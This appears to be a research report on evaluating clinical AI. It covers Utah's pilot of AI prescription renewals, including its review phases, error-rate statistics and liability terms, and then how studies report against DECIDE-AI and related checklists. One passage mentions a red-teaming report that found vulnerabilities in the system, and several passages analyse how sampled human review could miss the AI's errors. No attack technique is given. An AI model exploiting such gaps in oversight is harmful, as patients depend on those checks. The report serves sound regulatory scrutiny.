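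Griot and colleagues call Saint-Luc's assistant "non-interventional" and say that it leaves clinical decision-making unchanged. But the hospital notified the Belgian medicines agency that the assistant was a medical device, and the researchers place it in class IIa, above the lowest risk class. During general use, staff asked it for help with clinical decisions in 1,643 conversations. In one pilot conversation, a doctor asked what might explain a patient's low oxygen level. The assistant suggested tuberculosis, which the clinical team had not considered, and the doctor decided to test for it.

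## AI prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has agreed to let an AI system decide whether to renew a patient's existing prescription, unlike the assistant in Brussels, which gives staff information and leaves the decisions to them. The system belongs to Doctronic, a company that offers a free medical chatbot and $39 video visits with doctors. The state and the company signed the agreement in October 2025, and patients began using the system in January 2026. The results published so far cover only renewals that a doctor had to approve before they went to a pharmacy, and the state still has to decide what would justify removing that supervision.

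Doctronic justifies the pilot by saying that Utah has too few primary care doctors and that many renewals are routine. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, co-founder Matt Pavelle says that missed medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription. That share includes people who cannot afford their medicine, and a faster renewal would not help them.

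### What the system may renew

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Both sides signed it, despite the word "Draft" in the title. The legislature created the office in 2024 to run experiments like this one, in which the state suspends a rule for one company for a limited time. Doctronic's system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The original list of medicines it could renew had 192 entries, including vitamins, antidepressants, birth control pills and blood thinners.

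A patient proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks that the names match and searches Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor. Otherwise it asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent blood tests, and approves the renewal or refers the case to a doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it to a Doctronic doctor.

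These checks are better at establishing who the patient is and what they were taking than whether the medicine is still suitable. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written in May, acknowledges that dispensing records lack laboratory results, blood pressure readings and hospital discharge notes, and that this information matters most in long-term illness, the kind the pilot covers. The office nevertheless decided against requiring access to patients' full records. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share them or accept a free video visit, and record the reasons of those who decline. A strict requirement would have excluded many people without a regular doctor, a group that includes about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate.

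The office also argued that the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, so full records would add little. But the same memorandum proposes requiring recent blood tests for the blood thinner apixaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone, which were both on the list. It also proposes screening questions about bleeding before each blood thinner renewal, regular doctor visits, and the removal of flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug. The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a barbiturate used for headaches.

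### Who is responsible for a mistake

The agreement limits the state's power to enforce licensing rules. As long as Doctronic keeps to the terms, the licensing division will not treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice. It also will not discipline a Doctronic doctor just for being the named prescriber of a renewal that the AI authorised, provided the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. The agreement does not stop an injured patient from suing Doctronic.

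Under the agreement as signed, the named prescriber could face a lawsuit but not professional discipline for relying on the AI. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that a licensed doctor is behind every renewal and, incorrectly in the named prescriber's case, that the licensing standards for such professionals are "untouched".

Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 and six months of fees. The office objected in May, and now says that companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or self-insure.

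Every month, Doctronic must report how many renewals the system approved and refused, and how often doctors agreed. It must also report complaints and any harm "of which Participant becomes aware". The agreement sets no deadline for reporting harm and does not require the company to contact patients to check for it. The Kenyan trial had both a deadline and follow-up calls.

### Three phases without a pass mark

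The signed agreement sets out three phases:

| Phase | Cases | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in phase 2, which conflicts with the agreement.

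The state later changed the rule for leaving phase 1 so that each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group. This is an improvement because under the old rule, blood thinners could have moved to phase 2 based on 250 patients who mostly took antidepressants. If the groups are the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, doctors will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before all nine advance. But the new rule replaces the agreement's count of patients with a count of prescriptions. Pavelle says many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third medicine, so 250 prescriptions may come from far fewer than 250 people.

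Even after Doctronic reaches the number, the office must approve the move. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum score. The state was stricter with Legion Health, which has a similar pilot for psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with Legion's system in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

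Either the state or the company can end Doctronic's agreement at any time and for any reason. The agreement becomes void if the company breaks its obligations and cannot offer an adequate plan to fix the problem. No event, such as a death or a cluster of wrong renewals, automatically pauses the pilot. The office is therefore free to respond to the unexpected, but officials who have publicly backed the project must decide under pressure how much harm is too much.

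### What 250 reviewed cases can rule out

If doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2% (3 ÷ 250, by the rule of three). At that rate, 120 of every 10,000 renewals the system handled in a month would contain a serious error. The table shows how easily a review of 250 cases could miss rarer problems, and what reviewing all nine groups would add.

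| True rate of serious errors | Chance of seeing none in 250 | Chance of seeing none in 2,250 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | Almost zero |
| 1 in 500 | 61% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 11% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 80% |

The right-hand column applies only to the error rate across all the medicines. Each group still has only 250 cases, and the groups are broad. The cardiovascular group has about 40 drugs, so doctors would see an average of six prescriptions of each drug.

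More importantly, the calculation is also too generous because most renewals are appropriate, so a system that approved everything would usually be right. The pilot needs to show that the system stops dangerous renewals. If five of the 250 requests should be refused for a serious reason and the system catches all five, it could still be missing up to 45% of such requests (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Waiting for enough dangerous requests would take a long time, so testers could instead pose as patients with a known reason for refusal, such as a new kidney disease or an interacting drug.

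In Phase 3, reviewers would be slow to detect a later decline in the system's performance. Suppose the system issues 2,000 renewals a month and ten contain serious errors. A 5% sample has a 60% chance of missing all ten. By the time a reviewer finds one, the patient may have been taking the medicine for weeks.

### The first five months

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They thought 69% of the referrals were appropriate and 31% were too cautious.

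An agreement rate of 91% would fall well short of Legion's requirement, because it would mean about 22 disagreements in 250 renewals and Legion is allowed at most four. Fierce Healthcare reports a higher figure of 97%, which would still not meet the requirement. That figure counts a renewal as appropriate if either the first doctor or a second one approved it. The second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the rate.

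Some of the disagreement may reflect ordinary differences between doctors, who also renew prescriptions with little information. The state could test this by mixing AI renewals with ordinary ones and asking doctors to judge both without knowing which were which. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether 91% is better or worse than usual care.

The AI and the reviewing doctors can also agree on a wrong decision. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a recent hospital stay, both the AI and the doctor could wrongly approve the renewal. The state has begun an independent review, which will address the reviewers' ties to the company but will address the missing information only if the new reviewers can see patients' full records.

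Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The office is more cautious about such a change, saying "we aren't rushing to see that happen". If the company does make it, the count of 250 should start again, because the earlier agreement rate was measured on a different version of the system.

After about three months of use, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefit. Seven months after its launch, the system was still in phase 1. The original term ended in October 2026. In late November, the office still gave that date in its FAQ and said it would have to decide on any continuation.

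### Objections from doctors and security testers

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They had learned of the pilot only after it went live. They argued that every renewal is a clinical decision, and that patients can stay on outdated medicines for years if nobody reassesses their treatment.

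The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had vetted the plan and that a doctor was checking every renewal. The doctor's review is a good reason not to stop phase 1, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to renewals without a doctor. In its own letter, the American College of Physicians accepts that doctors currently review the decisions but says that agreement rates alone do not show the tool is safe to use independently. The board and the office have since set up a joint working group.

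A third-party red-teaming report, for which testers tried to make the system misbehave, found potential vulnerabilities. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied that the safeguards greatly limit the risk to typical users and that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. But someone trying to obtain drugs is not a typical user, and the original drug list included butalbital, which can cause dependence. Under the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*, applicants must give it a version to attack before they sign. That is sensible, but each later version would need the same test.

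TechTarget also reports criticisms from two academics. Michelle Mello of Stanford says the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. She also warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the original received. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania wants AI that works like a clinician to be covered by a licensing system, with common standards for when it is ready to practise.

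### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah has already widened the scope by adding companies rather than by changing Doctronic's product. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes three new pilots, covering acne treatment, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the pilots could eventually work without human review.

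The acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, is the largest step because the system diagnoses the condition and chooses the first treatment. No clinician has already decided that the patient should have the drug. The state has limited the pilot to mild acne and approved creams and gels, so a mistake should usually do less harm than a mistake with a blood thinner. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) starts the 12-month term when the product becomes available, whereas Doctronic's term began at signing, more than two months before launch. Its clause preserving legal remedies mentions people who are "physically harmed", which is narrower than "harmed" in Doctronic's agreement.

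Other states may follow. The law firm Hooper Lundy says Texas, Arizona and Delaware have similar frameworks, and Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. A bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in 2025 would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal rules for up to ten years.

### Device rules in the United States and Britain

Utah can suspend its own licensing rules but not federal law. Federal law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress exempted some decision support software in 2016. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must give its recommendations to a health professional. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

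The FDA relaxed its interpretation of this exemption in January 2026, in revised guidance on clinical decision support software. The FDA had previously treated software that gave a single specific recommendation as a device. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software that advises patients directly is still not exempt.

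Doctronic's system fits this scheme awkwardly. Phase 1 resembles exempt decision support because a doctor receives the recommendation and can examine the reasons for it, but the system also questions patients directly. When the state reduces its supervision in phases 2 and 3, no doctor sees the recommendation before the system acts on it, so the exemption should not apply and the same software would more clearly be a device.

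According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The Utah office says its agreements concern only professional practice, which states regulate, and do not affect the FDA's authority. But a decision not to intervene is different from clearance, for which the makers of the TREWS sepsis alert had to submit accuracy data from four hospitals. Without FDA intervention, the state's phases are the main public check on the system.

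Another federal agency, ARPA-H, is funding a project that does seek FDA authorisation. *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE* (Pennic, 2026) describes an award to build an autonomous AI agent for heart failure.

Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, took a different approach with its AI Airlock, launched in 2024. Companies work with the regulator and the health service on a question that existing rules handle badly, such as how to test a language model for hallucinations. They may use simulations or real settings, but taking part doesn't authorise a product or exempt it from device rules. This makes the Airlock safer for patients, and it helps the regulator decide what evidence to demand. But the regulator may learn little from it about how a product performs in ordinary use, which Utah's pilot could measure if the state followed patients properly. A regulator could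 first settle the tests and pass marks in an airlock, then let a system act on patients in a pilot like Utah's.

### Using DECIDE-AI when nobody makes the final decision

DECIDE-AI assumes that AI will support a person's decision. Phase 1 in Utah fits that assumption because a doctor reads the AI's recommendation and approves or rejects it. The guideline formally no longer applies from phase 2, but most of its items still cover information that readers need.

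| DECIDE-AI items | What to report when the system acts alone |
|---|---|
| Intended use (1, 2, 15) | The same, plus which decisions the system may make |
| Patients and users (3, 9) | Patients as users, and the pharmacists and doctors who can intervene |
| Inputs (4) | The same, plus what the system could not know |
| Workflow (5, 10b) | Who can stop a decision, and how much time they have |
| Changes (11) | The same, with results for each version |
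| Errors and harm (6, 13, 16) | The same, with active follow-up of patients |
| Agreement (12) | Independent reviewers' verdicts, and how often pharmacists or patients intervene |
| Human factors and learning curves (7, 14) | How patients, pharmacists and reviewers change with experience |

Agreement with the AI needs the most rethinking as a measure. A doctor who disagrees in phase 1 can prevent an error, but by phase 3 a reviewer can only discover it, perhaps after the patient has taken the pills. Only the pharmacist and the patient can still override the decision in time. Doctronic must measure how often each asks for a doctor, but a low rate could mean that the renewals are good or that pharmacists have stopped checking them. As with the sepsis advice, the rate is informative only if someone establishes which renewals were wrong.

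Learning curves also remain when no doctor makes the decision, because patients and pharmacists still adapt to the system. A patient who reports dizziness and then has to wait for a doctor may leave it out next time to get a quicker approval. The system would then refer fewer cases and seem to be working better, even though its decisions were based on less complete information. The state could check for this by comparing repeat users' answers over time and telephoning a sample of them. Pharmacists may also check the first AI renewals carefully but later ones hardly at all.

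## How closely published studies follow the guideline

The Boston team published no overall error count for AMIE, and the Brussels team never checked how often its assistant was wrong. Such omissions are common. Two reviews, one on glaucoma and one on acute respiratory failure, scored published studies against DECIDE-AI. In both, the typical study reported fewer than a third of the AI-specific items.

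### Two reviews and their results

In *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025) searched six databases for studies published between January 2020 and May 2023 in which AI diagnosed the eye disease glaucoma or tracked its progression. They screened 1,552 records and included 19 studies. Each study earned one point for every subitem it reported, up to 28 for the AI-specific part of the DECIDE-AI checklist and ten for the generic part. On average, studies reported 84.7% of the generic items but only 30.3% of the AI-specific ones.

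For *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* (2025), Gupta, Pearce and colleagues searched three databases up to January 2025. Of 5,987 citations, six studies, published between 2012 and 2024, qualified. Four of them tested tools that predict when a patient can come off a ventilator. Gupta and colleagues scored each study on DECIDE-AI's 17 main AI-specific items, without splitting them into subitems, and the studies reported a median of 3.5 items.

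The missing items were mostly about safety and users. None of the glaucoma studies listed the system's errors or explained how the team defined errors or looked for harm. None described how users learned the system, how much they used it, how it changed their work, how usable it was, or how their performance changed with experience. None of the respiratory studies reported errors or malfunctions, or a method for checking that the algorithm treated groups of patients fairly. Only one respiratory study described the users, and two covered usability.

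Readers need such details to interpret a result. In one of the respiratory studies, for example, only a quarter of the intensive-care doctors said they regularly used the tool.

### What a score can hide

The glaucoma scores probably make reporting look worse than it was. To separate live studies from in silico ones, Leonard-Hawkhead and colleagues included only studies whose patients had given informed consent. But patients can consent to the use of their scans in research without a doctor seeing the algorithm's output. The titles of several included papers suggest the researchers were comparing algorithms rather than testing one in a clinic. Studies without users have no learning curve to report, but they scored zero on that item because the reviewers had no "not applicable" category.

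The respiratory review by Gupta and colleagues required a comparison group, which DECIDE-AI makes optional, so it excluded early live studies without one. Three of the six included studies were randomised trials, for which CONSORT-AI would usually be the better guideline.

Many of the papers were also older than the guideline. Nine of the 19 glaucoma papers came out before May 2022, including the one with the highest score, a 2020 study of a smartphone vision test. These nine averaged 8.2 out of 28 on the AI-specific score, compared with 8.4 for the nine papers published after that month. Researchers had probably planned many of the later studies before the guideline existed, and none of the 19 papers cited it, so the similar averages do not show that it failed. Of the six respiratory studies, only one appeared after 2022. Both reviews are therefore more useful as a baseline than as a test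 of DECIDE-AI.

Another problem is that every item has equal weight. In the respiratory review, a paper gained as much for stating whether its data were available as it would have for reporting every serious error. *APPRAISE-AI Tool for Quantitative Evaluation of AI Studies for Clinical Decision Support* describes a scoring tool that gives items different point values. Different weights would let harm count for more, but someone has to choose them, and a study could still score high without reporting a safety result. Readers learn more from a list of the items each study reported than from a total score.

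The scoring rule can also change the result a great deal. In *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026) checked a much larger set of studies against CONSORT-AI: 74 reports of randomised trials, all but one of which tested a language model. They split each item into several questions and counted the item as reported only if the paper answered all of them. By this rule, 12% of reports explained how the team acquired and selected the data that went into the model. With partial credit, the figure was 46%.

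Finally, a paper can earn a point for describing work that was done poorly. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review that recommends DECIDE-AI for early live studies, warns that completing a checklist does not certify clinical usefulness. The review deliberately does not score older papers retrospectively.

### Studies that borrow the guideline

Some researchers cite DECIDE-AI for studies outside its scope. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested whether language models change their recommendations when patients state a preference, such as wanting fewer side effects even if it means a shorter life. Basu gave each of two written cases to four models, once with no stated preference and once with each of 12 different preferences. Basu reports following DECIDE-AI, although no clinician or patient used the models.

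It includes a checklist of 17 items, most of which do not match the published ones.

| Item | Published guideline | Basu's checklist |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | How the team recruited patients and recruited and trained users | Scientific background |
| 7 | Methods for studying human factors | Where the data came from |
| 12 | Agreement between users and the system | Flow of data through the study |
| 13 | Errors and harm | Baseline characteristics of the data |
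| 14 | Usability and learning curves | Summary of outcomes |

The substitute list leaves out most of what distinguishes DECIDE-AI from a general research checklist. Someone who reads only the statement in the methods section could reasonably think that clinicians had tried the models on patients. The paper also contains an arithmetic mistake, despite the checklist. The models' recommendations shifted by an average of 0.5 to 1.1 points on a scale where the largest possible shift is four. The paper reports this as 3–7% of the maximum, but it is 13–27%. The paper is otherwise unusually open, and it prints the full instructions given to the models, which most of the trials in Ko and colleagues' review do not.

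Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, was more careful. This benchmark study tested whether language models give fewer overconfident answers when told to check first whether they have enough information. Afrasyab followed only the "applicable principles" of DECIDE-AI and other guidelines, and marked the items on workflow, users and safety monitoring in the clinic as not applicable and explained why, so readers can see that this was not a live study. But little of what remains is specific to DECIDE-AI. Afrasyab justifies combining several guidelines by saying that none covers this kind of benchmark, although TRIPOD-LLM covers evaluations of language models.

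A Brazilian team had a better reason to borrow the guideline. *Development, Implementation, and Assessment of a Computer Decision Support System* (Marcolino, Rezende and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's tool for managing warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose depends on regular blood tests. The tool follows fixed rules rather than learning from data. For example, if the blood test is slightly too low and the patient has taken the drug as prescribed, it suggests considering a 10% increase in the weekly dose. The team argues that DECIDE-AI suits rule-based tools too, which seems right because a pharmacist can misread or over-trust advice from either kind of tool.

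Clinicians first spent eight months using a version of the tool without advice, in 4,022 consultations with 514 patients. Pharmacists in seven municipalities then tried the version with advice. The paper describes their training, how the team defined malfunctions, and what the pharmacists thought of the tool. It also acknowledges that patients had no part in planning the study. Most papers in the two reviews left out these subjects.

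The main results include no figures for how often pharmacists followed the advice or how many patients had a bleed. On patient safety, the team mainly points out that the advice comes from clinical guidelines and that the pharmacist makes the final decision. A reviewer could award a point for this, although clinicians in the simulated sepsis ward sometimes accepted dangerous advice.

Borrowing individual DECIDE-AI items can improve a paper, but citing the guideline as a whole can mislead readers about the stage of the research. Authors can avoid this by naming the items they borrowed and stating in the abstract whether anyone used the system's output in real care. *Before the Clinic* (2025) proposes design principles for earlier development and presents its framework as a way to prepare a system for a DECIDE-AI evaluation, not as a replacement for one.

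### What language models add to a report

A report on a language model needs details that matter less, or do not exist, for older kinds of AI. One reason is that the model can answer the same question differently each time. As *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* explains, the model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the less likely options are chosen:

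New probability of a token = p^(1/T) ÷ sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens

Here p is the token's original probability and T is the temperature. Suppose a model is completing the sentence "The infection is probably" and gives "viral" a probability of 80% and "bacterial" 20%. At a temperature of 1, those probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, they become 94% and 6%, and at 2, they become 67% and 33%. As the temperature approaches zero, the model almost always chooses "viral". Two teams could therefore get different error rates from the same model on the same question if they used different temperatures.

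Afrasyab measured this variation by running 40 test items five times on two models at a temperature of 0.8. A separate AI model judged whether each answer was unsafe. All five verdicts agreed only 68% of the time, although the average benefit of the new instructions was fairly stable. An average from a single run may be adequate for comparing two sets of instructions but give little information about how reliably the model would answer any one patient. Basu ran each combination only once and so could not measure this variation.

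The model can also change without the researchers' knowledge. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, a study of advice on vitamin D for children, notes that the same chatbot name may refer to different underlying models over time. The team in the Boston study changed AMIE's model itself and could report when it did so, but a team using a public chatbot may not know when the model changed. It could look for silent updates by asking the chatbot a fixed set of questions every week and comparing the answers, though it would need to ask each question several times to tell an update from ordinary variation.

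A useful report would cover at least the following:

| Detail | What to report | What could go unnoticed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact identifier, how the team accessed it, dates of use | Results may come from a model no longer available under that name |
| Instructions | Full text of every version and the date of each change | New wording may have raised or lowered the error rate |
| Sampling | Temperature, other settings, number of runs | A good answer may have been lucky |
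| Retrieval | Which documents the model could search, how recent they were, length limits | The model may never have received the relevant document |
| Updates | How the team checked for changes by the supplier | The results may combine two different models |
| AI judge, if any | The judge's model, instructions and settings, and its agreement with clinicians | The result may depend on which judge the team chose |

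Retrieval belongs on the list because the Brussels assistant was missing some pathology results, which a reader could not have guessed from the model's name alone.

The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of model. With Afrasyab's main AI judge, the new instructions reduced unsafe answers from 49.3% to 24.7%, a drop of 24.7 percentage points before rounding. With a judge from another company, the drop was only 13.1 points. Two doctors then reviewed answers that only the main judge had called unsafe, and they considered all 46 answers they could assess to be safe. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends reporting an AI judge's version, full instructions, scoring rubric and settings, and how it compares with clinicians.

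Researchers often report prompts and model versions incompletely. Only 27% of the reports in Ko and colleagues' review gave the system prompt, the standing instructions that developers write for a model. In *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, none of the eight studies reviewed gave its prompts in full, and three did not describe them at all. Ko and colleagues also rated only 23% of reports as complete on the model's version. Their strict rule required details such as whether earlier supporting studies had used the same version, so the other 77% may still have named a model.

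None of the 72 reports to which the item applied fully explained how the team handled poor-quality input. Ko and colleagues attribute this partly to the item, which was designed for images and other prepared data. People using a chatbot write their input as they go, so a team cannot check it against a fixed standard beforehand. This only partly excuses the omission, because a team can still report how many messages were blank, unintelligible or in a language the chatbot was not meant for, and what it did with them.

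### TRIPOD-LLM and CHART

Two newer guidelines cover much of this information. The Boston team used one of them, TRIPOD-LLM, which extends the TRIPOD guideline for prediction models. According to Ko and colleagues, it covers studies that develop, fine-tune or evaluate language models. It requires authors to report how they adapted the model, what it produced, how they wrote its instructions, and how it was updated.

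CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, is for studies of chatbots that give health advice. According to the vitamin D study, it emphasises the model's identity, how the researchers developed and submitted their questions, the standard they used to judge the answers, whether they kept the responses, and any potentially harmful advice. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, which tested five chatbots on vegetarian and vegan nutrition, shows how detailed the resulting reports can be. It records how the researchers accessed each chatbot, when and where they asked the questions, and where the questions came from.

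Neither CHART nor TRIPOD-LLM was designed for early live evaluation. Studies that follow CHART often involve no patients. For instance, *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* judged chatbots' answers to standard questions, and it warns that the findings are not evidence of patient outcomes. TRIPOD-LLM is broader, and researchers have used it for studies with patients, including *Evaluating interactions of patients with large language models for medical information*, which was part of a registered prospective study in urology. But a paper can describe a model and its instructions exactly without explaining how patients learned to use it, whether it lengthened appointments, or how the team looked for harm.

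A team running an early live study of a language model should use DECIDE-AI to report on the patients, users, workflow and harm, and TRIPOD-LLM to report on the model. It can put the model's instructions and settings in a supplement to keep the paper readable. CHART is more useful earlier, when researchers test a chatbot's answers before patients rely on them.

The number of checklists is becoming a problem. In February 2026, an international group published *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*. Another checklist, MI-CLAIM-GEN, covers research on generative models. *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health* found that 79 studies in that field met 45% of its items on average. Authors can choose the checklist that exposes the fewest weaknesses in their study. Journals could prevent this by specifying which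 guideline applies to each stage of evaluation.

### Whether guidelines improve studies

CONSORT-AI appeared two years before DECIDE-AI, so there is more evidence about its effects. In Ko and colleagues' review, the nine reports that cited CONSORT-AI fully reported 64.0% of the applicable items, compared with 46.6% for the other 65. After the reviewers corrected for multiple comparisons, the difference was clear for only two items: how people handled the model's input, and whether others could obtain the system or its code. Reports that cited the guideline were not clearly better at giving the model's version or analysing its errors.

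Even the overall difference may not be due to the guideline. Researchers who cite a guideline may already be more careful, or may work with a statistician who would have insisted on the same details. Ko and colleagues also cite an earlier review of 65 AI trials published after CONSORT-AI, in which the median trial reported 90% of the items. That is encouraging, but it does not show an improvement because there is no comparison with similar trials from before the guideline. Because the scoring rules differ, it is also unsafe to conclude that trials of language models report much less than other AI trials.

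Journals could directly test the guideline's effect on reporting by randomly choosing which authors must submit a completed checklist. Reviewers could then score the papers without knowing which authors had submitted one. But a checklist that authors first see at submission comes too late to improve the study itself. To measure whether it improves studies, funders could give the checklist to randomly chosen teams during planning, and later compare how many teams with and without it looked for errors systematically.

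Leonard-Hawkhead and colleagues recommend repeating their review now that authors have had time to learn about DECIDE-AI. A new review should include only studies in which the output could affect care. For each item, reviewers should judge separately whether it applied, whether the authors reported it, and whether the work was adequate.
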